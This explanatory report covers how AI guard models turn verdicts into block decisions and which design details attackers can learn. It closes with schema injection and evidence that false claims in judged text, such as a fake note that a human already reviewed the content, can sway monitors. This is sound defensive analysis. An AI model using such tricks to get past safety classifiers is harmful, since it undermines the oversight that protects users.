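# Guard Models Facing Adversaries Who Know Their Output Format and Decision Thresholds

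## What is a guard model, and how does its output become a decision?

A guard model is a language model that reads the messages going into or out of another AI system and judges whether they break a policy. Ordinary software then uses that judgement to allow the message, block it, or send it for closer review. Companies that run chatbots add guard models because a chatbot's own training to refuse harmful requests often fails against jailbreaks, which are requests worded to make the chatbot answer what it should refuse. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) report in *Constitutional Classifiers* that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, relying on its training alone, blocked 14% of a set of jailbreak attempts about chemical weapons. When separate classifiers also checked its inputs and outputs, about 95% were blocked.

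Anyone can download some of the best-known guard models, and vendors of the others publish harm categories and settings so that customers can configure them. An attacker may therefore know what a guard model is meant to detect, its output format, and the score at which the system acts. How much this knowledge helps the attacker depends on the steps between the arrival of a message and the decision about it.

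### From message to action

When a user sends a message to a chatbot protected by a guard model, software combines the message with, in many designs, a policy text containing the taxonomy, a list of harm categories and their definitions. The guard model reads this input and returns a verdict on the message in a fixed format called the output schema. The format must be fixed because a simple program has to find the verdict without understanding the text around it. The program converts the verdict into a value, and the system acts on that value.

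*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of guard models, describes a guard as a function that takes the user's request, the chatbot's reply, or the chatbot's internal activity while it runs, and returns "allow" or "block". If the guard returns "block", the user sees a stock refusal instead of the chatbot's reply. Under the survey's definition, a jailbreak succeeds only if the guard allows the content and the chatbot also produces something harmful, so a request that gets past the guard still fails if the chatbot declines it.

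A reply can be hard to judge without the request that prompted it. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* tells developers to leave out the reply when they check a user's message, but to include both when they check a reply. AI agents need more checkpoints because they also use tools. Microsoft offers four: the user's input, a tool call before it runs, the tool's response, and the final output. The checks on Anthropic's Fable models cover everything the model reads, including files, web results and stored memory. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* warns users that text they never typed can trigger a block.

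The code that reads a guard model's answer determines what happens when the answer contains no recognizable verdict. Mozilla.ai publishes a library, any-guardrail, that runs different guard models through one interface. According to Mozilla.ai's *Llama Guard* page, the library rejects a message if the word "unsafe" appears anywhere in that model's answer and accepts it otherwise. It would therefore accept a message even if the answer contained neither "safe" nor "unsafe". For another guard model, according to Mozilla.ai's *gpt-oss-safeguard* page, the library rejects the message if it can't find a verdict, which engineers call failing closed.

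Errors can also occur after the guard model gives its verdict. During an authorised test of Anthropic's classifiers, one participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets past the safeguards on most harmful requests in a domain. Sharma and colleagues traced this to a programming error. The classifier had correctly flagged the replies, but the system kept sending the user up to 128 more tokens (words or pieces of words).

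### From a word to a score

Behind a one-word verdict there are numbers. Before a language model writes its next word, it computes a raw preference, or logit, for every word it could write. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, turn these into a score by keeping the preferences for the two verdict words and ignoring all the others:

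p(unsafe) = exp(z_unsafe) / (exp(z_unsafe) + exp(z_safe))

Here z is the raw number the guard model assigns to each word and exp is the exponential function, so the score always falls between 0 and 1. If the guard model assigns 2.0 to "unsafe" and 1.0 to "safe", then exp(2.0) is about 7.39, exp(1.0) is about 2.72, and the score is 7.39 / 10.11, or about 0.73. The system compares this score with its cutoff, the score at which it acts. For the same guard model output, the system blocks the message if the cutoff is 0.5 and lets it through if the cutoff is 0.8.

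The formula simplifies to 1 / (1 + exp(−(z_unsafe − z_safe))), so the result depends only on the gap between z_unsafe and z_safe. A cutoff of 0.8 requires z_unsafe to exceed z_safe by at least 1.39 (the natural logarithm of 4), so the example, with a gap of 1.0, falls short. Cutoffs of 0.9 and 0.99 require gaps of at least 2.20 and 4.60, respectively.

Software that reads only the word also applies a cutoff, even if nobody chose one. If the guard model always writes the more probable of the two words, "unsafe" appears exactly when the score is above 0.5. Both Mozilla.ai integrations read only the word and return no score.

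A score of 0.73 means a 73% chance that the message is harmful only if the model is calibrated, meaning its stated confidence matches how often it is correct. Liu and colleagues tested nine guard models on 12 datasets and found large gaps between confidence and accuracy. The smallest average gap was 14.4 percentage points for requests (WildGuard) and 11.4 points for replies (MD-Judge). Several models, including Llama Guard 3, gave most of their answers on one test set with 90–100% confidence. Confidence here is the probability of the more likely word, so p(unsafe) tends to be near 0 or near 1. These models date from 2024 or earlier and newer ones may be better calibrated, but it seems safer to treat a score as a position on one model's own scale than as a probability.

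### Four designs

Meta's Llama Guard is a language model fine-tuned, or trained further, to classify content as safe or unsafe. Its output has a fixed format. The first line is "safe" or "unsafe", and after "unsafe" a second line lists the codes of the violated categories. The 14 codes run from S1 (violent crimes) to S14 (code interpreter abuse, meaning attacks on the tools that run code for a chatbot). The score formula applies to the first line. The codes let the system's operator treat categories differently, for instance by blocking anything about weapons of mass destruction but only logging unlicensed financial advice.

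The guard model's prompt contains the category list, and operators can rewrite the category descriptions to suit their service. According to Meta, the latest version is Llama Guard 4, a 12-billion-parameter model that accepts images as well as text. Llama Guard 3 remains in use. Meta still recommends the smallest Llama Guard 3 model for phones and similar devices, and Mozilla.ai's library supports only the Llama Guard 3 models.

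Some guard models are reasoning models that receive their policy at run time. OpenAI released two open-weight models of this kind in October 2025, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that the operator supplies a written policy along with the content, and the model writes out its reasoning and then a conclusion. The operator decides what to do with that conclusion. A conventional classifier never reads the policy it enforces, because it is trained on thousands of examples that people have labeled according to the policy. With gpt-oss-safeguard, a gaming forum could supply a policy about cheating and change the wording the next day without retraining the model.

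The operator also chooses the output format. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) lists support for structured outputs, which restrict an answer to a set of named fields, while Mozilla.ai's software prompts the model to end with "VIOLATION" or "SAFE". Neither format comes with a standard score. An operator could apply the formula to the final word, but the result would probably be less informative than it is for Llama Guard, because the reasoning written before that word has mostly determined it.

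This flexibility takes time and computing power, and OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate. In OpenAI's hardest internal test, the models had to apply several policies to each text, and an answer counted as right only if every label matched. The larger model scored 46.3%, against 52.2% for Safety Reasoner, the in-house tool the release is based on. To save computing power, OpenAI runs Safety Reasoner only on content that small, fast classifiers select. The two October 2025 models are still the only ones in Mozilla.ai's list.

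Microsoft's Foundry platform grades content in each of four categories (hate, sexual, violence and self-harm) as safe, low, medium or high severity. Microsoft describes the graders as neural classification models, so they may not be guard models in the strict sense of a language model, but their output becomes a decision in the same way. The severity level is a coarse score, and the operator sets the cutoff for each category at low, medium or high.

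Microsoft's labels for these settings are reversed. Its table calls the low setting "least restrictive" and the high setting "most restrictive", but it describes low as flagging content of low severity and above, and high as flagging only the most severe content. Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, which covers the older version of the platform, supports the descriptions over the labels, since it calls filtering at low, medium and high the "strictest" configuration. An administrator who relied on the labels and chose high for safety would let medium-severity content through.

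Microsoft sets the default cutoff for text at medium, so the service blocks content rated medium or high and passes the rest. The default for image models is low. When content is flagged, a control on a model can either "annotate", which attaches the finding and lets the content pass, or annotate and block.

Some guard models score a reply as it is written. Chatbots usually show replies word by word, and a classifier that checked only the finished reply would have to hold all of it back until the end. Anthropic's output classifier, as Sharma and colleagues first described it in January 2025, produces a score at every token. Each score estimates, from the text so far, whether the complete reply will be harmful. If the score passes the cutoff, the reply stops.

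That version judged replies without the request beside them. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a successor that reads the two together and works in two stages. The first is a linear probe, a very cheap classifier that takes a weighted sum of the chatbot's own internal activations. The system smooths the probe's output over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word cannot set off the alarm. If the smoothed value passes a cutoff, the exchange goes to a second classifier, a fine-tuned version of the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system combines the two results:

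z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

Each z here corresponds to the lead in the earlier formula. For example, a probe value of 1.0 alone would give a score of 0.73. If the second-stage value is −2.0, the combined value is 0.55 − 0.90 = −0.35, which gives a score of about 0.41, so the second classifier has pulled the score below 0.5. (The inputs are invented, but the weights are real.) Anthropic ran this system silently on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout December 2025. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system would have refused 0.05%, or fewer than one in a hundred escalations.

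By late 2026, classifiers of this general kind are standard on Anthropic's models. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists six models that have them, including the small Haiku 5.5. The newest release is Fable 5.2, from November 2026. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), it is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, which only approved organisations can use. Fable has cybersecurity and biology safeguards that make it fit for general release.

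The action taken when a classifier fires has also changed. For Fable 5 and 5.1, Anthropic's apps now pass the request by default to a less capable model: Opus 5 for biology and Opus 4.8 for offensive cybersecurity. Developers who connect their own software have to turn this fallback on. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) shows that, without it, their software receives a normal response with "refusal" as the reason for stopping and, usually, a category such as "cyber" or "bio", but no field for a score. If fallback is on and the block comes partway through a reply, the text already shown stays and the other model continues from there.

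### False positives and misses

A guard model can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a harmless message that it flags, and a miss, or false negative, is a harmful message that it passes. The false positive rate is the share of harmless messages that it flags. Raising the cutoff reduces false positives but increases misses.

Fable 5 had many false positives at its launch in June 2026. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the system switched to a weaker model when asked "What is protein?" Anthropic had deliberately launched it with nearly all biology queries blocked, and *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a safety margin of very likely harmless content that the classifier blocks anyway. Anthropic's August update cut biology-related switches by about 85% in testing.

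Whether a given block is an error depends on the policy. Anthropic still intends to stop Fable 5 from helping with professional virology or drug design, because the same work could serve a weapons programme. A vaccine researcher who is blocked will see a false positive, but by Anthropic's definition the classifier has worked correctly, because Anthropic counts a block as a false positive only if the content is outside the policy's scope.

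False positive rates also vary widely with the messages in the test. Mozilla.ai tested its integrations of Llama Guard 3 and gpt-oss-safeguard on XSTest and OR-Bench, two collections of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Llama Guard 3 flagged 2.8% of the XSTest prompts and 12.6% of the OR-Bench prompts, while gpt-oss-safeguard flagged 10% and 43.9%. The gpt-oss-safeguard rates depend partly on the policy the testers supplied, so they are a poor guide to how the model would perform under a different one.

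The 0.05% that Cunningham and colleagues report from live traffic is the share of all queries refused, including any real attacks. If nearly all traffic is harmless, the false positive rate is at most about 0.05%. An early prototype of Anthropic's classifiers, tuned for robustness above everything else, refused roughly 44% of traffic on the company's chat service, which is too much for a commercial product.

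### Where the taxonomy, the output schema and the cutoff sit

An adversary might know any of three things about this chain, and each belongs to a different link. The four designs also keep them in different places:

| Design | Taxonomy | Output schema | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | In the prompt; Meta's default categories also shaped the training | "Safe" or "unsafe", then category codes | In effect 0.5, unless the operator computes a score and sets another |
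| gpt-oss-safeguard | In the policy the operator writes | Reasoning, then a conclusion in the form the operator requests | No numerical cutoff as normally used |
| Microsoft's filters | Four published categories | A severity level for each category | Low, medium or high for each category |
| Anthropic's classifiers (January 2026) | In a set of written rules that guides the making of training data | Numerical values, updated as the reply grows | One for escalation, another for refusal |

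The taxonomy enters the process before the guard model gives a verdict. Someone who knows the taxonomy knows which subjects the model looks for and roughly where each category ends. How quickly it can be changed depends on the system. The operator of gpt-oss-safeguard can change it by editing text, whereas Anthropic had to rewrite its rules, generate new training data and retrain the classifier before it could narrow the biology block.

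The output schema defines how the guard model passes its result to the program that reads it. Llama Guard receives the categories, the conversation and the instructions on how to answer as a single text, and it also answers in text. The words that decide the outcome are ordinary ones that a user could also type. Anthropic's probe produces a number directly from internal activations, so at that stage there is no written verdict to imitate.

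The software applies the cutoff last, and an operator can change it without changing the guard model. Microsoft's customers can specify a different filter configuration for a single request. So someone who has downloaded Llama Guard's weights can compute the exact score of any message, but still has to find out or guess the cutoff a particular service uses.

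## What can outsiders know about a guard model, and why do defenders assume they know it all?

How much outsiders can learn about a guard model depends mostly on how its supplier distributes it. Anyone can download an open-weight guard model, including its weights (the numbers that training produces). The vendor of a cloud service keeps the weights on its own machines but documents the service's settings for customers. A laboratory's private classifier protects only the laboratory's own products, so outsiders depend on what the laboratory chooses to publish.

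| | Open-weight guard model (Llama Guard, gpt-oss-safeguard) | Documented cloud service (Microsoft's filters) | Private classifier (Anthropic, January 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxonomy | Llama Guard's default categories are public; with gpt-oss-safeguard each operator writes its own | Public: four categories | The subject is public: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
| Output schema | Public, unless the operator designs its own | Public: a severity level for each category | Public in outline: two numbers and the formula that combines them |
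| Cutoff | The operator's choice; some developers publish recommended values | The options and the default are public; a customer's own choice is not | Public only as targets, such as a refusal rate |
| Weights | Public | Private | Private |
| Policy text | Llama Guard's default text is public; an operator's own text is private unless the operator publishes it | The documentation describes the categories and severity levels | The paper names the subject of the written rules; its main text does not print them |
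| Monitor's reasoning | Llama Guard writes none; gpt-oss-safeguard's goes to the operator | None: the service returns a severity level | None: the system produces numbers |

### How the details become public

Anyone who runs an open-weight guard model needs to know how to read its answers, so its developer can hardly keep the output schema secret. *SentGuard* (2026) describes a guard model that checks replies while a chatbot is still writing them, and prints both its prompt and its schema. The answer starts with a verdict of safe, uncertain or unsafe, so that software can act before the supporting details arrive. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), on a guard model for AI agents, also prints formatting rules, including some meant to keep the model's explanation from causing errors in the program that reads the answer. Other researchers repeat such details. *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety test for Arabic,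 lists the fields in the answers of Qwen3Guard, another downloadable guard model: a safety label, a harm category and, for replies, whether the chatbot refused.

Some developers publish cutoffs as well. *PGuard* (2026) presents an Alibaba system that reads a chatbot's internal activations while the chatbot writes, much as Anthropic's probe does. Alibaba gives the taxonomy (29 categories in nine groups) and refers readers to an appendix for the cutoffs, which differ between requests and replies and between text alone and text with images. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026) describes a small Bangla-language filter and gives its entire decision rule. The filter refuses a message if its "unsafe" score is at least 0.43. It sends any other message for review if its uncertainty (1 minus the probability of the likeliest label) is at least 0.45, and allows the rest. The developers keep a second profile, with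 a refusal cutoff of 0.35, for operators who want to catch more harmful messages.

Published values are only a guide, since an operator can change them without telling anyone, but sometimes outsiders have little left to guess. Qwen3Guard labels content safe, unsafe or "controversial". According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), controversial content counts as unsafe in strict mode and safe in loose mode. An outsider who doesn't know which mode an operator uses has only two possibilities to consider.

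Hosting a guard model in the cloud doesn't make it private either. NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b* offers Meta's latest Llama Guard as a hosted service and lists its hazard categories, and the same weights are still available for download.

The monitor's reasoning is what outsiders are least likely to see, partly because many guard models don't write any. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark for reasoning models, compares downloadable guard models and marks gpt-oss-safeguard and Octopus as explaining their verdicts, but not Llama Guard, ShieldGemma or WildGuard. An operator using gpt-oss-safeguard can review its reasoning without showing it to users. But anyone can run the same model under their own policy and see how it reasons there.

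### What Anthropic printed

A private classifier can still have a largely public design. The January 2026 paper by Cunningham and colleagues gives the formula Anthropic's system uses to combine its two scores. It also explains how the researchers trained the probe, including the loss function (the measure of error that training tries to reduce).

Outsiders can make only limited use of the formula because they can't calculate the probe's value. They would need Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activations and the probe's learned weights, and Anthropic has released neither. Hiding the two numbers in the formula, 0.55 and 0.45, would probably have achieved little. When the researchers tried different weightings on an earlier pair of the same kind, an equal split came close to the best result, so a reader who guessed 0.5 and 0.5 would have been nearly right.

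The paper's main text gives the targets that the researchers used to set the cutoffs, but not the cutoffs themselves. In several experiments, they chose the cutoff that made a classifier refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, so readers can tell how strict the system is on ordinary traffic. In an earlier two-stage version, they set the first stage to flag the vast majority of examples from internal red-teaming, meaning authorised attempts to defeat the system.

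OpenAI has disclosed its private system, Safety Reasoner, indirectly by releasing gpt-oss-safeguard, which takes the same approach. Outsiders can't inspect Safety Reasoner or read all the policies it applies, but they can study gpt-oss-safeguard in as much detail as they like.

### "The enemy knows the system"

Security engineers have long designed systems as if the adversary knew all of these details except a small, deliberately chosen secret, instead of trying to predict which ones the adversary would know.

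The rule comes from cryptography. In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs published an article on military ciphers that set out six requirements. *Kerckhoffs’ Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) lists them. One is that the system must not depend on being secret, so that an enemy could steal it without causing trouble. Another is that users must be able to change the key easily. The key is the short secret, such as a word or number, that determines how two correspondents scramble their messages. An army that loses a cipher machine can issue new keys overnight, but inventing a new method and retraining every operator would take far longer. Petitcolas concludes that any secret could become a point of failure, so a secure system should have few secrets and be able to replace them easily.

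In 1949 the American mathematician Claude Shannon made the same assumption in the mathematics of *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*, writing that "the enemy knows the system being used". He expected readers to object that a codebreaker often doesn't know this. He answered first that this ignorance can be treated as part of the key. For example, an enemy who is unsure which of three types of cipher produced a message has to work out the type as well as the key itself. He also argued that the assumption is safe because it is pessimistic, and realistic in the long run because a designer must expect the enemy to discover the system eventually.

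Shannon's first answer is useful well beyond ciphers because it lets a designer estimate how much protection obscurity adds. Hiding which of three methods is in use can at most triple the number of possibilities an attacker must consider, which is far less protection than a good key provides.

Computer security adopted the principle under the name "open design". Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder included it in their 1975 rules for secure computer systems, arguing that protection should depend on keys or passwords and never on attackers' ignorance of the mechanism. Openness also lets many people review the mechanism without weakening it.

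Designers who follow Kerckhoffs's principle assume that everything but the key is public when they judge whether a system is strong enough, but they can still keep the details private. Anthropic can withhold its classifiers' cutoffs and still ask whether the classifiers would hold up if the cutoffs leaked. Whether withholding them slows real attackers is a separate question that only evidence can answer.

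### How machine learning adopted the rule

Machine learning researchers came to the principle through image classifiers. A small change to a picture, often too slight for a person to notice, can make a classifier mislabel it. Researchers call such a picture an adversarial example. In the 2010s they proposed many defences against adversarial examples that failed soon after publication.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. The developers of all nine claimed that their defences worked even against an adversary with full access to them. Seven appeared strong because they happened to deprive standard attack programs of the signal those programs use to improve an attempt, but their weaknesses remained. Attacks designed for the particular defences defeated six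 of the seven completely and one partially. The developers of one defence had reported 80% accuracy on altered images for its strongest version, and the new attack cut this to 30%.

Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defence has been completely specified, using knowledge of how it works. Only the threat model limits the attack, meaning the stated assumptions about what the adversary wants, knows and can do. In an adaptive test of a guard model, the tester likewise waits until the design is fixed, learns how it works, and then plans the test.

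If developers run a fixed set of known attacks, adjust the defence until it blocks them and report the result, they have measured how well it handles attacks devised for other systems. Athalye and colleagues therefore require a new adaptive attack after every change to the defence, and compare the last one to a final exam on questions nobody has seen. Real adversaries can also design their attacks after the defence is fixed. Papernot (2018), in *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, notes that an adversary generally has less work to do when the defender commits to an approach first, and a company makes that commitment when it releases a guard model.

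Athalye and colleagues list what a defender might reveal or hide: the architecture, the weights, the training algorithm and data, any randomness used at run time, and the kind of answer an outsider gets from the system. They consider a threat model compelling only if the adversary knows at least the architecture and training algorithm and can send queries, though the weights may stay private. Anthropic comes close to giving the entire public this minimum knowledge and access, since its paper describes the design and training method and anyone can use the protected chatbots.

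Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, are stricter. They tell researchers to assume the adversary knows exactly how a defence works, and consider it unreasonable to expect the algorithm to stay secret, even where outsiders can't inspect the model. They see no justification for studying an adversary who is unaware of the defence, since defeating one is the bare minimum. One reason they give is that a defence that withstands an adversary who knows everything will also withstand one who knows less, but the reverse does not follow.

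Papernot (2018) gives two further reasons why hiding a model gains little. First, the model may not stay private, because an insider can leak it or someone can recover it from a device that runs it. Second, outsiders may not need the original, because they can often build an approximate copy from its answers. Different models tend to make many of the same errors, so weaknesses in the copy are likely to exist in the original too.

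The drawback of assuming full knowledge is that hardly any guard model is likely to pass the strictest version of the test, because an adversary needs to find only one weakness, while the defender has to show that there are none. A developer who insisted on passing could end up with something like Anthropic's early prototype, which refused 44% of traffic. Carlini and colleagues accept that a study's purpose should shape its threat model, and give the example of a spam detector that real spammers can't inspect, but they ask researchers to state and defend such assumptions.

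### What would the key be?

Carlini and colleagues allow a defence to have secrets, as a cipher does, but the defender has to justify them. Generally, a legitimate secret is easy to replace if it leaks, and an adversary who can query the system freely can't extract any information about it. They say random numbers that the system draws afresh for each input can qualify, but a fixed random quantity that it adds to every output does not, because anyone can work it out from the outputs.

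A guard model's cutoff makes a poor key, even though it looks like the natural candidate. It is a number the operator can change in seconds, and for a private classifier it is usually among the last things to become public.

One problem with hiding the cutoff is that it can take so few values. Shannon's example of a modest cipher is simple substitution, which replaces each letter of the alphabet with another. It has 26! possible keys (26 × 25 × ... × 1), or about 4 × 10^26. A cutoff with two decimal places, like those in *BanglaVeilGuard*, has 99 possible values between 0 and 1, and Microsoft's customers choose among three levels. In Shannon's terms, hiding the cutoff multiplies the adversary's possibilities by 99 or by three.

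More decimal places would not help much. Two cutoffs behave identically unless some message scores between them. The Bangla filter's developers chose their cutoff using 348 messages, which could distinguish at most 349 settings. In practice the number is lower because scores tend to bunch near 0 and 1, so a change from 0.43 to 0.44 may have no visible effect. For many systems, "perhaps a hundred" distinguishable values is a generous estimate.

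A system with many cutoffs doesn't escape this problem, because a text request about one subject meets only the few that apply to it. Suppose each of PGuard's 29 categories had separate cutoffs for requests and replies, and for text with and without images. There would be 116 numbers to hide, and their possible combinations would far outnumber the keys of Shannon's cipher. But a cipher's key protects a message as a whole, while the hundred or so cutoffs that don't apply to a request make it no harder to get that request past the guard.

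An adversary also doesn't need to know a cutoff exactly, unlike the key to a modern cipher, which produces nonsense if one digit is wrong. A harmful message that a guard model mistakenly scores at 0.10 passes whether the cutoff is 0.35, 0.43 or 0.50. The exact value matters only for messages that score near it.

The requirement that queries reveal nothing is just as hard to meet. The cutoff helps determine whether the system allows or blocks each message, and users can usually see which happened. An operator can limit how much these outcomes reveal, but can't serve users without revealing something.

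A cutoff's best feature as a secret is that it is easy to replace, but replacing it also changes how the guard model performs. Shannon showed that for the ciphers he called "pure", which include simple substitution, all keys are essentially equivalent, so a new key works as well as the old one. Each cutoff, however, strikes a different balance between misses and false positives, so an operator who changed it every day for secrecy would change the error rates every day too. If the service could tolerate only values from 0.35 to 0.50, the operator would have just 16 settings to choose from at two decimal places.

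The cutoff has relatively few possible values, and even a vast number would not be enough to keep it secret. Shannon calculated that about 30 letters of intercepted English normally leave only one plausible solution to a simple substitution cipher, even though the cipher has 4 × 10^26 possible keys.

### Other candidates

The weights of a private guard model have the opposite strengths. Nobody could guess so many numbers, but replacing them means training again, which takes far longer than issuing a new password. Papernot's point about shared errors also applies to the replacement, since a classifier retrained on similar data will probably repeat many of its predecessor's mistakes. Knowledge of the old classifier therefore keeps some of its value, whereas a stolen cipher key becomes worthless when the user changes it. The weights of open-weight guard models are already public, and as the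 *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out about open-weight models in general, nobody can recall weights after their release.

Policy text is easier to replace, at least for a guard model that reads its policy at run time. OpenAI often launches a new model under stricter policies and adjusts them as it learns about the risks, so what an outsider learns in the first week may soon be out of date. A policy can also be worded in endless ways, but two wordings of the same rule should produce the same verdicts. If they don't, at least one is producing errors, and the operator would do better to fix those than to rely on them for unpredictability. Changing the rules themselves does alter the verdicts, but operators do that because they want to allow or forbid something different, and they can't do it every time they suspect a leak.

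Fresh randomness fits the rule best, since there is no lasting secret to steal, but its record is mixed. One defence that Athalye and colleagues examined resized and padded each image at random before classifying it. Its developers reported 32.8% accuracy under their own strongest attack. Athalye and colleagues knew the range of random choices but not which one the system would make, and they reduced the accuracy to zero with an attack designed to work across the whole range. The result may not carry over from image classifiers to guard models, but it shows that a secret can meet both of Carlini and colleagues' conditions and still give no protection if the classifier makes the same error under every random choice.

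Unlike a cipher, a guard model may not need a key. A cipher has to give its intended reader something that the enemy lacks. Shannon pointed out that a system with only one possible key has no secrecy, because the reader and the enemy would then have the same information. A guard model only has to judge messages correctly. If it always did so, its developers could safely publish its taxonomy, schema, cutoff and weights, because a harmful request would still score as harmful. Knowing the design helps an adversary because the guard model makes mistakes, including mistakes about which words in its input are instructions and which are text to judge.

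## Can text inside a message be mistaken for the monitor's verdict?

Schema injection occurs when a judged message contains text that imitates the monitor's fields or verdict, and the guard model or the software around it mistakes them for real ones. An adversary who knows the output schema knows what to imitate. The attack's success depends on how well the system separates the judged text from the policy and the instructions, and a guard model that reads them all as one stream of text can't guarantee that separation.

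### Why a database has a boundary and a language model doesn't

Database developers had a similar problem, SQL injection, and largely solved it. Many websites keep their data in databases that take commands in a language called SQL. Suppose a site looks up customers by pasting whatever name a visitor types into the middle of a command. A visitor can then type something that the database reads as the end of the name and the start of a new command.

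The remedy is the parameterised query, in which the program sends the database a command with a gap in it and sends the name separately. The database treats whatever goes into the gap as a name, even if it looks like a command.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models, unlike databases, don't process commands and data differently. A language model only predicts the next token from all the text so far. SQL injection peaked around 2010 and is now rare on websites. David C thinks that prompt injection, in which a model treats untrusted text as an instruction, may never go away in the same sense. He advises developers to limit the damage with ordinary software and to beware of any product that claims to stop it.

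A database can store a name without interpreting it, but a guard model has to interpret a message to judge it. No design can therefore keep the message from influencing the verdict. At most, a designer can aim for a verdict that depends on what the message requests rather than on what it claims about its own status.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, turn a related requirement into mathematics. They ask that decisions such as refusals depend only on the meaning of untrusted text and never on how someone has encoded it, and they prove that a model which processes trusted and untrusted text together can't guarantee this. One step of the proof imagines an observer who sees the model's internal representation of a piece of text and has to say whether the text came from a trusted source. If both sources are equally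 likely, the lowest possible error rate is

error = ½ × (1 − TV)

TV is the total variation distance, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. With a TV of 0.9, the observer is wrong at least 5% of the time, and the error reaches zero only when TV is 1.

The overlap is certain at the model's input, where the word "safe" has the same representation whether it comes from the operator's policy or from a stranger's message. Later layers add context, including the word's position, and could in principle separate the two completely. Pant and colleagues assume, without deriving it, that some overlap remains in those layers. Their theorem rules out a guarantee under that assumption, but it doesn't estimate how often a real guard model would err, and a good one might err very rarely.

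The theorem does not apply to three kinds of design: those that process trusted and untrusted text in separate networks, those that block untrusted text from reaching certain computations, and those that leave the decision to an outside program. A guard model that sends its score to ordinary software probably doesn't fit the third kind, because the software acts on a score that still comes from processing trusted and untrusted text together.

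### A false verdict or a misread one

Schema injection can succeed in two ways. In a persuasion failure, text in the message leads the guard model to give the wrong verdict, and the software reads that verdict correctly. In a parsing failure, the guard model gives the right verdict, but the software mistakes other text for the verdict and acts on it.

Parsing failures are most likely when a guard model explains its verdict, because the explanation may quote the message, and a program that searches the whole answer for a verdict word may find the quoted one. The type of error depends on which word the program searches for. Mozilla.ai's integration of Llama Guard looks for "unsafe" anywhere in the answer, so a quotation could produce a false positive but couldn't hide a real "unsafe". A program that looked for "safe" would do much worse, because it could match a quoted "safe" and would also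 match the end of "unsafe".

Knowing the output schema helps an attacker more in causing parsing failures than in persuading a language model. A program compares characters, so an imitation with the wrong field name or word does nothing. A language model also responds to meaning and style, so a rough imitation may be enough to sway it. Careful programming can prevent nearly all parsing failures, but nobody has a comparable defense against persuasion.

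### Evidence that claims in the text can sway a monitor

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (September 2025) describes tests of the company's classifiers by two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute. The testers found that they could bypass early versions of the classifiers entirely by adding certain annotations, such as a false claim that a human had already reviewed the content. Anthropic has since patched the weakness.

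Anthropic doesn't say what the annotations looked like, how often they worked or what the patch changed. The testers had far more access than the public, so it's unclear whether an outsider would have found the same thing. The annotations seem to have influenced the classifier's assessment rather than been mistaken for its verdict. The output classifier that Anthropic described in January 2025 returned numbers, so there was no written verdict for the software to misread. If the annotations got past a classifier of that kind, they must have lowered its score.

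A claim of human review is a false statement about the message, not an instruction. A guard model could correctly treat the claim as part of the message and still let it influence the verdict.

Research on code review offers a way to measure this kind of influence. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) gave language models C and C++ functions to check for security flaws, along with notes from an analysis program, some of them false. False notes that a safety check was present lowered the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points, compared with true notes about the same operations. False notes that a check was missing never significantly lowered accuracy, and often raised it, because the models looked for the check and found it. The pattern held when Liu and Gao repeated the comparison on seven new models from four vendors.

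"A human has reviewed this" is an assurance, the type of claim that those models checked least. But the comparison with guard models is loose, because the code auditors were supposed to use the notes, whereas a guard model has no reason to rely on a message for evidence of that message's status.

The evidence is less alarming when the false claims are inside the judged material. Thornton (2026), in *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, added misleading comments to 100 flawed pieces of code, including claims that someone had already approved the code. Across eight models, detection changed by between −5% and +4%, and no change was statistically significant. Thornton suggests that the task helps, because a reviewer can see the flaw in the code whatever the comment claims. The same might be true of a guard model that reads a plainly harmful request.

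Thornton wrote the comments once and didn't refine them against any model. Liu and Gao report that another team repeatedly refined its misleading text and hid 32 of 33 real vulnerabilities from working review systems. The two results are compatible if most false claims fail but a persistent adversary can find the ones that succeed.

Verdicts can also change when nobody is trying to change them. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) added retrieved documents, the kind chatbots look up to help them answer, to the input of several guard models. On average, this flipped 10.9% of verdicts on requests and 8.4% of verdicts on replies. In a sample of 150 flips on replies, 64% were changes for the worse. Some of the effect of any injected text may therefore come simply from adding more text.

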